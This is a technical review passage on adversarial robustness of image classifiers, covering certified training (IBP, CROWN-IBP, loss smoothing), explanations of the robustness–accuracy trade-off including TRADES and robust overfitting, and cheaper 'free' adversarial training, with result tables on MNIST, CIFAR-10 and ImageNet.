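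At the last layer, the method assembles a set of worst-case logits: the lower limit for the correct class and the upper limits for all the others. Cross-entropy rises when the correct score falls or a wrong score rises, so the loss on these logits is at least as large as the loss on any image in the ball. The training loss is

κ · L(ordinary logits) + (1 − κ) · L(worst-case logits).

Gowal and colleagues tightened this bound by computing the margins directly from the last hidden layer. Suppose a hidden unit h lies between 1 and 3, the correct class scores 2h and another class scores h. Bounding the two scores separately gives the intervals [2, 6] and [1, 3], which allow a margin as low as 2 − 3 = −1. Computing the margin directly gives 2h − h = h, which is at least 1.

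In an untrained network the intervals are so wide that training on them directly is unstable. Gowal and colleagues therefore started with ε = 0, where the two losses are equal, and slowly raised it while lowering κ from 1 to 0.5. Their tests showed that the gradual increase in ε was necessary. They often trained at a larger radius than the one they tested.

Computing the intervals takes about as much computation as two forward passes through the network. On a small MNIST network, one training epoch took 1.5 seconds with ordinary training, 3.5 seconds with IBP, 8.5 seconds with seven-step PGD and two minutes with the linear relaxation.

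The next table gives their best results. The exact solver had up to ten minutes per image. The last three MNIST rows all come from one network, trained at ε = 0.4.

| Images | ε | Unaltered | PGD | Proved by IBP | Proved by exact solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 98.94% | 97.89% | 97.08% | 97.77% |
| MNIST | 0.2 | 98.34% | 96.10% | 95.47% | 95.52% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 98.34% | 93.88% | 91.79% | 91.95% |
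| MNIST | 0.4 | 98.34% | 89.66% | 84.99% | 85.12% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 70.16% | 54.91% | 44.12% | 50.02% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 49.49% | 34.77% | 31.56% | 32.04% |

On MNIST at 0.3, certified accuracy rose from 56.9% with the linear relaxation to 91.95%, which is higher than the 2017 challenge network's 88% accuracy under the best known attacks. The 0.4 row shows that digits are still separable at that radius, a question Sharma and Chen had left open when their adversarial training collapsed there. Gowal and colleagues' own PGD training at 0.4 did not collapse either.

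At the larger radii, the crude interval bounds prove almost as many images robust as the exact solver does, because training has adapted the network to the bound. The intervals are therefore tight only for networks trained on them.

Results on CIFAR-10 were weaker. At 2/255, the linear relaxation had done better, with a proved accuracy of 53.9%. Zhang and colleagues learned from the 8/255 network's creators that it also needed an extra loss on PGD images. Without that loss, the exact solver proved 27.1% accuracy. Clean accuracy was about 50%, while adversarial training can reach 87%.

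IBP did scale to bigger problems. Gowal and colleagues trained the first network with a meaningful certified accuracy on ImageNet images shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. Its certified accuracy at ε = 1/255 was 6.1%, while random guessing among the 1,000 classes would score 0.1%. The network classified only 16% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 48% for an adversarially trained one.

### CROWN-IBP

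Training on intervals alone often diverged because the bounds are loosest when training begins. Zhang and colleagues developed CROWN-IBP, which combines IBP with a tighter bound from CROWN, a verification method that bounds activation functions with straight lines.

A forward pass first uses IBP to compute an interval [l, u] for the input z of every unit. A backward pass then works from the margin at the output back to the pixels, replacing each unstable ReLU with one of two lines. The upper line is u(z − l)/(u − l), the long side of the triangle relaxation. The lower line is z if u is larger than −l, and 0 otherwise. To get a lower bound on the margin, the pass uses the lower line where the unit raises the margin and the upper line where the unit reduces it. The layers then merge into a single linear function of the pixels, and the formula for linear classifiers gives its minimum over the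 ball.

In the toy margin, 1.5 − max(0, x) − max(0, −x), both units reduce the margin, so the bound uses their upper lines, (x + 1)/2 and (1 − x)/2. These add up to 1 for any x, so the bound on the margin is 0.5, which is the true minimum, while IBP gives −0.5.

Ordinary CROWN computes the intervals by running a backward pass for every unit in every layer. CROWN-IBP runs it only for the output classes, so with ten classes the backward pass takes about as much computation as ten forward passes. Training uses a weighted average of the CROWN and IBP bounds on the margin, which is itself a valid bound. The weight on the CROWN bound usually starts at 1 and falls to 0, so the tighter bound stabilizes early training and only the IBP bound is used by the end. At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues kept the CROWN bound throughout training.

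They compared the methods on the same large CIFAR-10 network at 8/255, with three schedules for κ, the weight of the ordinary loss.

| Training | κ | Unaltered | PGD, 200 steps | Proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0 throughout | 40.59% | 31.04% | 28.78% |
| IBP | 1 to 0.5 | 50.99% | 31.86% | 27.32% |
| IBP | 1 to 0 | 41.57% | 31.27% | 29.19% |
| CROWN-IBP | 0 throughout | 45.98% | 34.58% | 33.06% |
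| CROWN-IBP | 1 to 0.5 | 54.53% | 34.26% | 30.45% |
| CROWN-IBP | 1 to 0 | 44.73% | 34.29% | 32.24% |

CROWN-IBP has higher clean and certified accuracy under every schedule. Keeping more weight on the ordinary loss raises clean accuracy but lowers certified accuracy.

RobustBench reports an accuracy of 32.64% under AutoAttack for the network in the last row. Its true robust accuracy therefore lies between 32.24% and 32.64%, so a future attack could lower the figure by at most 0.4 percentage points, or 40 of the 10,000 test images. AutoAttack found nearly all of this network's errors, while the 200-step PGD attack missed errors on at least 1.65% of the images.

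A small gap means the robustness is known precisely, but it can still be low. This network misclassifies more than half of the unaltered images. Networks trained with the 2017 recipe are much more accurate, both on clean images and under AutoAttack, but their robustness is not proved for any image.

### Why do looser bounds train better networks?

IBP's success was puzzling, because its bounds are loose and verification works better with tight ones. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021), in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, trained the same networks with five kinds of bound and certified each one with the bound it was trained on. They measured each bound's tightness on an ordinary network, as the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius. In the table, DeepZ is equivalent to Wong and Kolter's bound, and hBox treats stable units exactly and gives unstable ones plain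 intervals. "CROWN over IBP intervals" means CROWN-IBP without the final switch to IBP.

| Bound used in training | Tightness | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | Jumps | High sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% | 29.0% | No | No |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% | 20.0% | Yes | No |
| CROWN over IBP intervals | 2.15 | 75.4% | 24.3% | Yes | Yes |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8% | 22.8% | No | Yes |
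| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% | Out of memory | Yes | Yes |

hBox's bounds are strictly tighter than IBP's, so on the best IBP-trained weights it would certify every image that IBP certifies. With a perfect training algorithm, hBox would therefore do at least as well as IBP. Its worse results must come from the search for good weights, and Jovanović and colleagues traced the problem to two properties of the bounds.

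One is discontinuity. Take an output max(0, x + w) + 1, with x between −1 and 1 and an adjustable weight w. For any w between −1 and 1, the true minimum is 1, which IBP computes exactly. CROWN chooses its lower line by comparing the two ends of the interval [w − 1, w + 1]. When w is zero or below, it uses the line 0 and gets the correct bound of 1. When w is above zero, it uses the line x + w, and the bound drops to w. At w = 0.1 the bound is only 0.1, and following its gradient increases w, although lowering w by 0.1 would restore the bound to 1. The example also shows that CROWN can be looser than IBP. On an IBP-trained MNIST network at ε = 0.3, Zhang and colleagues verified 89.3% of digits with IBP and 34.7% with CROWN.

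The other property is sensitivity, or how complicated the bound is as a function of the weights. If training shifts the first-layer weights along a straight line, IBP bounds change piecewise linearly. CROWN and DeepZ divide by u − l at every unstable unit, and these fractions compound from layer to layer. For two hidden layers of 100 units, the bound can be a ratio of polynomials of degree up to 60,000. Such a function can have many poor local optima where training gets stuck.

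In a more direct test of discontinuity, Jovanović and colleagues loosened IBP by widening every interval by a fixed amount before each ReLU. They then made a strictly tighter variant, in which the widening changed in jumps but never exceeded the fixed amount. At one setting, the fixed version reached 73.4% certified accuracy on MNIST, while the variant reached 78.3% with few jumps, 68.0% with more, and 24.9% with more still. Tighter bounds therefore helped when there were few jumps, but additional jumps outweighed the benefit. They also altered existing bounds to remove jumps or sensitivity, but each change tended to damage another property, and none of the altered bounds beat IBP.

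This explains why tight bounds fail, but not why a bound as loose as IBP works. Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, studied how networks adapt to IBP. They defined propagation tightness as the width of the smallest box that holds the true outputs, divided by the width of the IBP box. For two linear layers, it compares |W₂W₁| with |W₂||W₁|. Suppose one pixel feeds two units with weights 1 and −1. If the output adds the units, the pixel's effects cancel, so the true width is zero while the IBP width is positive, and the tightness is 0. If the output subtracts the second unit from the first, the effects add and the tightness is 1.

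IBP is exact for two linear layers only if all paths from a given input to a given output have the same sign. Random weights almost never meet this condition. With a middle layer of 500 units, the expected tightness before training is about 0.056, and it falls exponentially with depth. IBP training increases tightness. Mao and colleagues measured a local version of tightness on a four-layer CIFAR-10 network.

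| Training | ε | Unaltered | Tightness | Proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 2/255 | 81.2% | 0.001 | – |
| PGD | 8/255 | 69.3% | 0.007 | – |
| IBP | 2/255 | 63.0% | 0.803 | 51.3% |
| IBP | 8/255 | 42.2% | 0.977 | 31.0% |

For the PGD-trained network at 8/255, IBP overestimates the width by a factor of about 140, so it cannot prove anything. For the IBP-trained network, the bound is almost exact, but this exactness restricts the weights. When every hidden unit connects to all the inputs and outputs, an exact bound fixes most of the signs in the combined weight matrix. In a 10 by 10 matrix, only 19 of the 100 signs are free. Mao and colleagues attribute the low clean accuracy to this restriction and note that robustness does not generally require such tight bounds.

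### Making tight bounds trainable

Smoothing the loss should help if jumps and local optima are the obstacle. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (Balauca, Müller and colleagues, 2024) replaces the loss at the current weights with its average over weights shifted by random Gaussian noise. The paper proves that this average has no jumps, even where the original loss does. In the example with w = 0.1, noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 often shifts w below zero, where the bound is 1. The slope of the averaged bound is about −0.8 instead of 1, so training moves w in the right direction.

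Their first method estimates this slope from loss values alone. It draws 128 random shifts, compares the loss when each is added to and subtracted from the current weights, and favours the directions that lower the loss. The next table compares the certified accuracy of all three methods on a small convolutional network, using a strong verifier for each.

| Images | ε | IBP | CROWN | CROWN, smoothed |
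|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 91.23% | 90.04% | 91.53% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 77.23% | 66.69% | 74.28% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 37.69% | 36.72% | 38.95% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 25.72% | 22.97% | 22.19% |

Smoothing put CROWN ahead of IBP at the two small radii but not at the large ones, and at 8/255 it made CROWN slightly worse. Balauca and colleagues suggest that large radii require the stronger restriction that IBP imposes.

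A second method averages ordinary gradients at two shifted points and is up to 40 times as fast. It lacks the same guarantee, because a gradient computed on either side of a jump does not reflect the jump. In the example, the averaged gradient would still point the wrong way, but the method worked in practice. On a five-layer CIFAR-10 network at 2/255, certified accuracy was 45.36% with IBP, 53.16% with plain CROWN and 54.91% with smoothed CROWN.

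Most of that gain came without smoothing, which suggests the puzzle arises mostly at large radii. Jovanović and colleagues had tested only radii of 0.3 on MNIST-sized images and 8/255 on colour images. At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, the 2018 linear relaxation had already beaten IBP, and Zhang and colleagues had kept the CROWN bound until the end of training.

The computation required still limits training with tight bounds, and Balauca and colleagues could not use CROWN training on the seven-layer network that is now standard in this work. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) still describes tighter relaxations as consistently worse for training. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) reports that the leading methods all rely on IBP and that the newer ones combine it with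 the loss on attacked images.

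## Why robust training lowers ordinary accuracy (2018 to 2026)

Networks trained on attacks also lose clean accuracy, though less than networks trained on bounds, which lose much of it. Adversarial training lowered the clean accuracy of the wide 2017 CIFAR-10 network from 95.2% to 87.3%. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) measured how this loss depends on the attack radius. They trained smaller CIFAR-10 networks at different radii and attacked each one at the radius used in its training.

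| Images | ε | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, adversarial training | Robust accuracy, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 99.31% | 99.36% | 95.05% |
| MNIST | 0.2 | 99.31% | 98.99% | 92.86% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 99.31% | 97.37% | 89.92% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 92.20% | 89.64% | 69.92% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4/255 | 92.20% | 86.54% | 57.79% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 92.20% | 79.57% | 41.93% |

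Training on equal parts unaltered and attacked images recovered some of the lost accuracy on unaltered images. With perturbations of up to 8/255, it raised this clean accuracy to 84.72% but lowered robust accuracy to 37.56%.

Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved clean accuracy on MNIST when they trained on only a small number of images. As they added more images, the benefit shrank and then turned into a loss. Many researchers had expected adversarial training to improve clean accuracy, because attacked images are extra training examples with correct labels, and extra examples usually help.

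### A conflict built into the data

Tsipras and colleagues suggested that the loss of accuracy may be unavoidable, and proved that it is for a task they constructed. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One feature, x₁, equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. Each of d other features comes from a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

Let p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03. A single weak feature matches the label's sign 51% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 weak features has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign is right 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can shift every feature by 2η = 0.06 moves that mean to −0.03y, which makes the sign wrong 99.9% of the time. The attacker cannot flip the sign of x₁, because that would take a change of more than 1.

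The theorem covers every possible classifier for this task. If its clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ, then its robust accuracy against an attacker with ε ≥ 2η is at most

pδ / (1 − p).

The limit follows from counting inputs. Out of 10,000 inputs, x₁ agrees with the label in 9,500 and disagrees in 500. When the attacker alters one of the 9,500, its weak features point to the opposite label from x₁, so it looks like an unaltered input from the group of 500 that has the opposite label. A classifier that gets a fifth of the attacked 9,500 right must therefore get a fifth of the unaltered 500 wrong. Those 100 errors make δ = 1%, and the 1,900 correct answers under attack give a robust accuracy of 19%. The classifier can't avoid the limit by getting attacked versions of the other 500 inputs right, because each correct answer there leads to 19 errors on unaltered inputs.

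At δ = 5% the cap rises to 95%. A classifier that uses only x₁ reaches it, with 95% accuracy on both clean and attacked inputs. Tsipras and colleagues proved that adversarial training of a linear classifier produces this solution, while ordinary training produces one with over 99% clean accuracy and under 1% robust accuracy. More data would not raise the cap, which applies even to a classifier built with exact knowledge of the distributions.

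The proof assumes that the reliable feature is sometimes wrong, that every other feature is weak, and that an attacker can make the weak features of one class look exactly like those of the other. Together, these assumptions rule out any classifier that is both highly accurate and robust. Such a classifier seems to exist for photographs, because people can still name the object after a change of 8/255. Tsipras and colleagues replied that people score below the best networks on some benchmarks, perhaps because the networks use brittle features that people ignore. Even if a perfect classifier exists, a network that has relied on such features will lose accuracy when adversarial training stops it from using them.

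"Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy" gives some evidence that robust training lowers accuracy by making classifiers ignore features that are only weakly correlated with the label. In a linear classifier that tells 5s from 7s, ordinary training gave weight even to pixels with almost no correlation to the label, while adversarial training ignored every pixel below a certain correlation. This shows that ordinary classifiers use weak features, but it leaves open whether images also contain enough reliable ones to replace them.

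### Too few training images

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied a task where an accurate and robust classifier exists but is hard to find. The two classes have average images θ and −θ, each with d pixels whose values have magnitude about 1. Each image is its class average plus normal noise with standard deviation σ, which may be as large as a small multiple of the fourth root of d.

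One labelled example is then enough for 99% clean accuracy. A number of examples proportional to ε²√d is enough for 99% robust accuracy. With fewer than about ε²√d / log d examples, no learning method can do noticeably better than guessing, whatever network or computing power it uses. At a fixed radius, the gap between the two requirements grows roughly with the square root of the number of pixels.

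The formula for linear classifiers, in which an attack lowers the score by ε‖w‖₁, explains the gap. Suppose d = 10,000, each entry of θ is 1 or −1, and σ = 4. A classifier that uses a single example as its weights gives new images an average score of 10,000 in favour of the correct class, with a standard deviation of about 1,700, so it is almost always right. But the weights are mostly noise, and their absolute values add up to about 33,000, so an attack with ε = 0.5 lowers the score by about 16,500. Averaging 16 examples removes much of the noise and reduces the sum of the absolute values to about 11,700. The same attack then lowers the score by about 5,800, and the answer stays correct.

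A second version of the task uses pixels that are exactly 1 or −1, much like those of MNIST. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to become robust. But rounding each pixel to the nearer of the two values undoes any change smaller than 1, so a single example is again enough. Schmidt and colleagues built fixed thresholds into the first layer of a neural network, which greatly reduced the number of training images it needed on MNIST but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

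They also trained networks on subsets of SVHN, a collection of more than 600,000 photographs of house numbers. Clean accuracy stopped improving with far fewer training images than robust accuracy did. This result supports the theory's explanation of low robust accuracy. The theory does not explain the fall in clean accuracy, because in the Gaussian task the averaged weights that withstand attacks also classify unaltered inputs correctly.

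### How far apart the classes are

Whether an accurate and robust classifier exists for real images depends partly on how close the classes are to each other. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the distance from each training image to the nearest image of a different class. They defined distance as the largest difference at any pixel, so ℓ∞ balls of radius ε around two images can overlap only if the images are at most 2ε apart.

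On CIFAR-10, the closest two training images from different classes were 0.212 apart, more than three times the 0.063 at which balls of radius 8/255 around them would touch. The closest test and training images from different classes were 0.220 apart. On MNIST, the closest training pair was 0.737 apart, enough to keep even balls of radius ε = 0.3 separate. On SVHN, the distance was 0.094, excluding three duplicate or very noisy images.

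Yang and colleagues proved that separation of this kind allows a classifier to have perfect accuracy and robustness at the same time. If the classes are at least 2r apart, the classifier can assign each image to the class with the nearest member. An image that an attacker moves by less than r is still within r of its own class and more than r from every other, so the classifier's answer cannot change.

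They concluded that the trade-off is not intrinsic to image classification. They replied to Tsipras and colleagues that the classes in the 2018 task overlap, because its normal distributions have infinitely long tails, and that the task's attacker is much stronger, relative to the distance between classes, than the usual attacks on images.

The theorem assumes access to every possible member of each class, while a network is trained on 50,000 images. Separation is also a weak condition in 3,072 dimensions, where two different photographs nearly always differ a lot in at least one pixel. Two frogs can be as far apart as a frog and a truck. A classifier that copies the label of the nearest training image could therefore be robust around every training image and still misclassify many new ones. *Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020) formalizes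 this caution with a lower bound on the data needed for robust learning, which holds even when a perfectly robust linear classifier exists. Yang and colleagues weakened the case for a built-in conflict between robustness and accuracy, but their theorem does not show how to find the robust classifier.

### How correct examples can raise the error

Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, found that robust training can lower clean accuracy even when a perfect robust predictor exists, the learner can represent it and every extra example is correctly labeled. This can happen when data is scarce and the learner chooses the simplest function that fits it.

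Suppose the true weights on two inputs are 1 and 0, and the training data contain no information about either. A learner that chooses the smallest weights consistent with its data sets both to 0. If we add one correct example, in which both inputs and the output are 1, the learner sets both weights to 0.5. This moves the first weight closer to its true value but the second further from it.

The effect of the extra example on the error depends on how much each input varies at test time. If the first has variance 1 and the second has variance 10, the extra example raises the average squared error from 1 to 0.25 + 2.5 = 2.75. A second, different example would determine both weights and remove the error. Adversarial training may raise error in a similar way when it makes a network fit fine detail around each training image at the expense of the broad pattern.

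If adversarial training lowers ordinary accuracy because the training set is too small, more data should reduce the loss. Raghunathan and colleagues found that the gap in clean accuracy between ordinary and adversarial training on CIFAR-10 shrank as the training set grew. In earlier MNIST experiments by Tsipras and colleagues, however, the gap grew with more data, and *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) cites a proof that this can happen in some settings.

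The analysis also suggests a remedy called robust self-training. An ordinary network first labels a large set of unlabelled images, and a second network then trains on these and the original labelled images, using both attacked and unaltered versions. For linear regression, Raghunathan and colleagues proved that this never increases the ordinary error. On CIFAR-10, with 500,000 extra images, it raised the accuracy of the 2017 recipe from 87.3% to 91.8% on unaltered images and from 45.8% to 58.5% under PGD. Ordinary training with the same extra images reached 96.4% on unaltered images, so the gap between ordinary and robust training narrowed from 7.9 percentage points to 4.6.

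### TRADES

A training method can also let its user choose how much clean accuracy to give up. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, began by splitting the robust error into two parts:

robust error = natural error + boundary error.

The natural error is the share of unaltered images that the classifier gets wrong. The boundary error is the share that it gets right but that an allowed perturbation can move across its decision boundary. The wide 2017 network had a natural error of 12.7% and a boundary error of at least 41.5%, the difference between its clean accuracy and accuracy under PGD.

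Reducing natural error can increase boundary error, the other part of robust error. Zhang and colleagues divided a line into strips of width ε with alternating labels. A classifier that labels every strip correctly has no natural error, but an attacker can push any point into a neighbouring strip, so the robust error is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same answer has a natural error of 50% and a boundary error of zero.

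Their method, TRADES, has a term in its loss for each part. For an image x with label y and a network that outputs class probabilities P, training minimises

L(x, y) + β · max D(P(x), P(x′)), over all x′ in the ball around x.

L is the usual cross-entropy on the unaltered image. D measures how much the predicted probabilities for the attacked image differ from those for the original, usually with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. PGD adversarial training pushes the prediction for the attacked image towards the correct label, whereas the second term of TRADES pushes it towards the network's prediction for the original. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* that a stability term like this needs no labels, so unlabelled images can help to reduce it.

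The weight β determines which kind of network has the lower training loss. Suppose that with two classes, network A gives the correct class a probability of 90% on the original image and 60% on the attacked one, while network B gives it 70% and 65%. The first term of the loss is 0.105 for A and 0.357 for B, and the second is 0.226 for A and 0.006 for B. With β = 1, A has the lower total, 0.33 against 0.36, but with β = 6, B has the lower total, 0.39 against 1.46. As β grows without limit, the second term dominates, and a network whose output doesn't depend on the image minimizes the loss.

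Yang and colleagues trained networks with three weights on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031 and on Restricted ImageNet at ε = 0.005. Restricted ImageNet is a set of ImageNet photographs sorted into a few broad classes, such as dogs and birds. The researchers measured robust accuracy with ten steps of PGD.

| Training | CIFAR-10, unaltered | CIFAR-10, PGD | Restricted ImageNet, unaltered | Restricted ImageNet, PGD |
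|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.81% | 0.00% | 93.47% | 7.89% |
| TRADES, β = 1 | 84.96% | 43.66% | 92.27% | 79.90% |
| TRADES, β = 3 | 85.55% | 46.63% | 90.75% | 82.28% |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 84.46% | 48.58% | 88.92% | 82.13% |
| PGD adversarial training | 83.51% | 43.51% | 90.33% | 82.25% |

On Restricted ImageNet, each increase in the weight β lowers clean accuracy, and increases beyond β = 3 don't improve robustness. On CIFAR-10, clean and robust accuracy both rise between β = 1 and β = 3, so the network trained at β = 1 had not reached the best possible balance between them.

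Dropout, which switches off random units during training, gave further evidence that robust networks can regain some clean accuracy without becoming less robust. With β = 6 on CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy under PGD from 48.58% to 52.32% and clean accuracy slightly, to 84.69%. With β = 3 on SVHN, clean accuracy rose from 91.85% to 94.10% and accuracy under PGD from 54.37% to 62.41%. Plain PGD training on CIFAR-10 benefited less, gaining 1.7 points of clean accuracy but losing 0.4 under attack. Even the best of these CIFAR-10 networks scored more than seven points below an ordinarily trained network on unaltered images.

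### Robust overfitting and early stopping

All the robust CIFAR-10 networks in that comparison classified about 99% or more of their unaltered training images correctly. Fitting the training images this closely does little harm in ordinary training, and researchers commonly train for as long as they can. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) showed that such a close fit does great harm in adversarial training.

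They repeated the 2017 CIFAR-10 experiment at ε = 8/255 for 200 epochs (passes through the training data) and cut the learning rate (the size of each change to the weights) by a factor of ten after epochs 100 and 150. Soon after the first cut, accuracy on test images under ten-step PGD jumped to 56.8%. It then fell 8.2 points to 48.6% by the end of training, while robust accuracy on the training images kept rising. Clean test accuracy rose only from 86.1% when robust test accuracy peaked to 86.6% at the end.

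The same decline, called robust overfitting, appeared on other datasets. Robust accuracy fell from a peak of 61.0% to 54.4% by the end of training on SVHN at 8/255, and from 37.3% to 14.5% on ImageNet at 4/255. Smoother learning-rate schedules and larger networks did not prevent it, although larger networks were more robust throughout.

Rice and colleagues then found that stopping the 2017 recipe early matched virtually all the gains that newer training algorithms had reported. TRADES had reached about 57% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, ten points above the 2017 recipe, but its training had stopped soon after the first reduction in the learning rate. When Rice and colleagues let it continue, its robust accuracy fell to 49.4%. They also stopped the 2017 recipe at its best point and tested it with the same network design and 20-step attack, where it reached 57.7%, compared with the 56.6% reported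 for TRADES.

Choosing the best epoch using the test images is a form of cheating, but it made little difference here. On a smaller network, choosing it with 1,000 held-out training images gave 53.1%, compared with 53.3% with the test set. The next table shows how other standard remedies for overfitting performed on that network. "End" is the average over the last five epochs, except for early stopping, where it is the accuracy at the chosen epoch.

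| Remedy | Robust accuracy, end | Robust accuracy, best epoch |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | 53.1% | 53.3% |
| Penalty on absolute weights | 47.0% | 51.4% |
| Penalty on squared weights | 44.8% | 53.6% |
| Blanking out a patch of each image | 51.2% | 53.3% |
| Blending pairs of images | 50.9% | 53.7% |
| 500,000 extra images with computed labels | 52.9% | 59.8% |

Only the extra images, combined with early stopping, clearly beat early stopping alone. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) reported that with 20 million generated images, the network performed best at the end of training and early stopping hardly mattered. Robust overfitting is therefore strong evidence for the shortage of data that Schmidt and colleagues had described. It explains the loss of robustness but not the loss of clean accuracy, because clean accuracy at the best epoch was still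 about nine points below that of ordinary training.

### Borderline and hard images (2026)

Recent work has examined which training images cause the loss of ordinary accuracy. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) studied images close to the decision boundary, where a conflict between accuracy and robustness should be sharpest. They trained a ResNet-18, a fairly small residual network, on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs with PGD at 8/255. They counted an image as borderline if the network classified it correctly but an attack a tenth as strong, at 0.8/255, could fool it.

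They then weakened the perturbations on these borderline images alone, to 0.8/255 or to zero. Robustness hardly changed, while clean accuracy varied with the strength of the perturbation and improved at a suitable setting. Weakening the perturbations on all the other images made the network much less robust. Full-strength attacks on borderline images therefore lowered clean accuracy without improving robustness, which suggests a fault in training. If a conflict in the data had caused this part of the accuracy loss, the network should have become less robust when they removed the attacks.

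Wang and colleagues' training method keeps the perturbation on borderline images small. It also creates two attacked versions of each image and trains the network so that its prediction for a blend of the two matches the same blend of its predictions for the unattacked versions. They report a better balance of clean and robust accuracy than four standard methods and 14 recent ones, on CIFAR-10 and two harder datasets. They also use the Gaussian task to argue that unlabelled examples can close the gap between ordinary and robust error, though the number needed grows with √d. Their explanation that faulty training lowers accuracy is therefore compatible with the explanation that there is too little data.

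Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, ranked the CIFAR-10 training images by how often the network got them wrong during training, and tracked the 10,000 hardest and the 10,000 easiest. When the learning rate fell at epoch 100 of PGD training, robust accuracy began to rise on the hard images and to drop rapidly on the test set, while accuracy on the easy images did not change. Both the rise and the drop were stronger at larger perturbation radii. With ordinary training, test accuracy dropped only slightly.

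Lee and colleagues concluded that the network memorises the labels of hard images without learning anything that carries over to new ones. Dropping these images partway through training improved test accuracy under attack, a larger gain than the same step gave in ordinary training. The network trained on all the images had a clean accuracy of 87.19% and a robust accuracy of 51.80%. Leaving out the 10,000 easiest images, a fifth of the training set, left clean accuracy almost unchanged at 87.27%.

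The best cut-off for dropping images is hard to find, so they keep all the images and soften the labels instead. Harder images get softer labels, which require less certainty from the network. Their results explain robust overfitting better than they explain the loss of clean accuracy before overfitting begins. The borderline-image experiment is more direct evidence about that earlier loss, although it covers one small network on one dataset.

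*SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) argues that part of the loss in clean accuracy comes from the defences themselves, many of which gain robustness by making the network less flexible, through stronger penalties or reduced capacity. The 2026 findings suggest that faulty training and scarce data, rather than a built-in conflict between robustness and accuracy, are the main cause of the loss at the usual radii. A smaller conflict of the kind that Tsipras and colleagues described remains possible, since no method has yet made a network robust on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 while keeping all the clean accuracy of ordinary training.

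## What the attacks cost in computing time, and cheaper training (2019 to 2026)

Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy. It also takes more computing time than ordinary training, and most of that time goes into the attacks. An ordinary update takes one forward pass through the network to compute the loss and one backward pass to compute the gradient. With k attack steps, an update takes k + 1 of each. The seven-step CIFAR-10 recipe of 2017 therefore takes about 8 times as much computing as ordinary training, and the 40-step MNIST recipe takes about 41 times as much.

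Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, timed the CIFAR-10 recipe at 5,418 minutes, or about four days, on one Titan X graphics processor, compared with 780 minutes for ordinary training of the same network. The ratio of 6.9 is a little below the rule's 8, perhaps because an attack step does not need the gradient for the weights. On ImageNet, one group had trained against 30-step attacks, which took 31 times the computation of ordinary training, and had used 128 V100 processors, more than all but a few laboratories could afford.

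### Reusing the backward pass

Computing the gradient for the weights already requires a backward pass through almost the whole network, so extending that pass to the pixels adds very little computation. Shafahi and colleagues took both gradients from the same pass. They used the weight gradient to update the weights and the pixel gradient to move every pixel by ε, then clipped each pixel to within ε of its original value.

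"Adversarial Training for Free!" (2019) introduced "free" training, which trains on the same batch m times in a row. Each pass gives only one attack step, so the repeats let the perturbation develop over m steps. Dividing the number of epochs by m keeps the total number of passes the same as in ordinary training. The perturbation left over from one batch is the starting point for the next. The paper reports tests on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255.

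| Training | Unaltered | PGD, 20 steps | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.01% | 0.00% | 780 |
| Free, m = 2 | 91.45% | 33.92% | 816 |
| Free, m = 4 | 87.83% | 41.15% | 800 |
| Free, m = 8 | 85.96% | 46.82% | 785 |
| Free, m = 10 | 83.94% | 46.31% | 785 |
| PGD, 7 steps | 87.25% | 45.84% | 5,418 |

With eight repeats of each batch, free training reached slightly higher robust accuracy than the 2017 recipe in a seventh of the time. More repeats lowered clean accuracy, as they do even in training without attacks.

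Free training also made adversarial training on ImageNet feasible on a single workstation. A network trained at ε = 2/255 on four P100 processors in less than 50 hours reached 43.4% accuracy under 50-step PGD. Its accuracy on unaltered images was 64.4%, compared with 76.0% for an ordinarily trained network. At ε = 4/255, free training reached 31.9% under attack, compared with 36.4% for training with two PGD steps, which took 3.5 times as long.

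### One step from a random start

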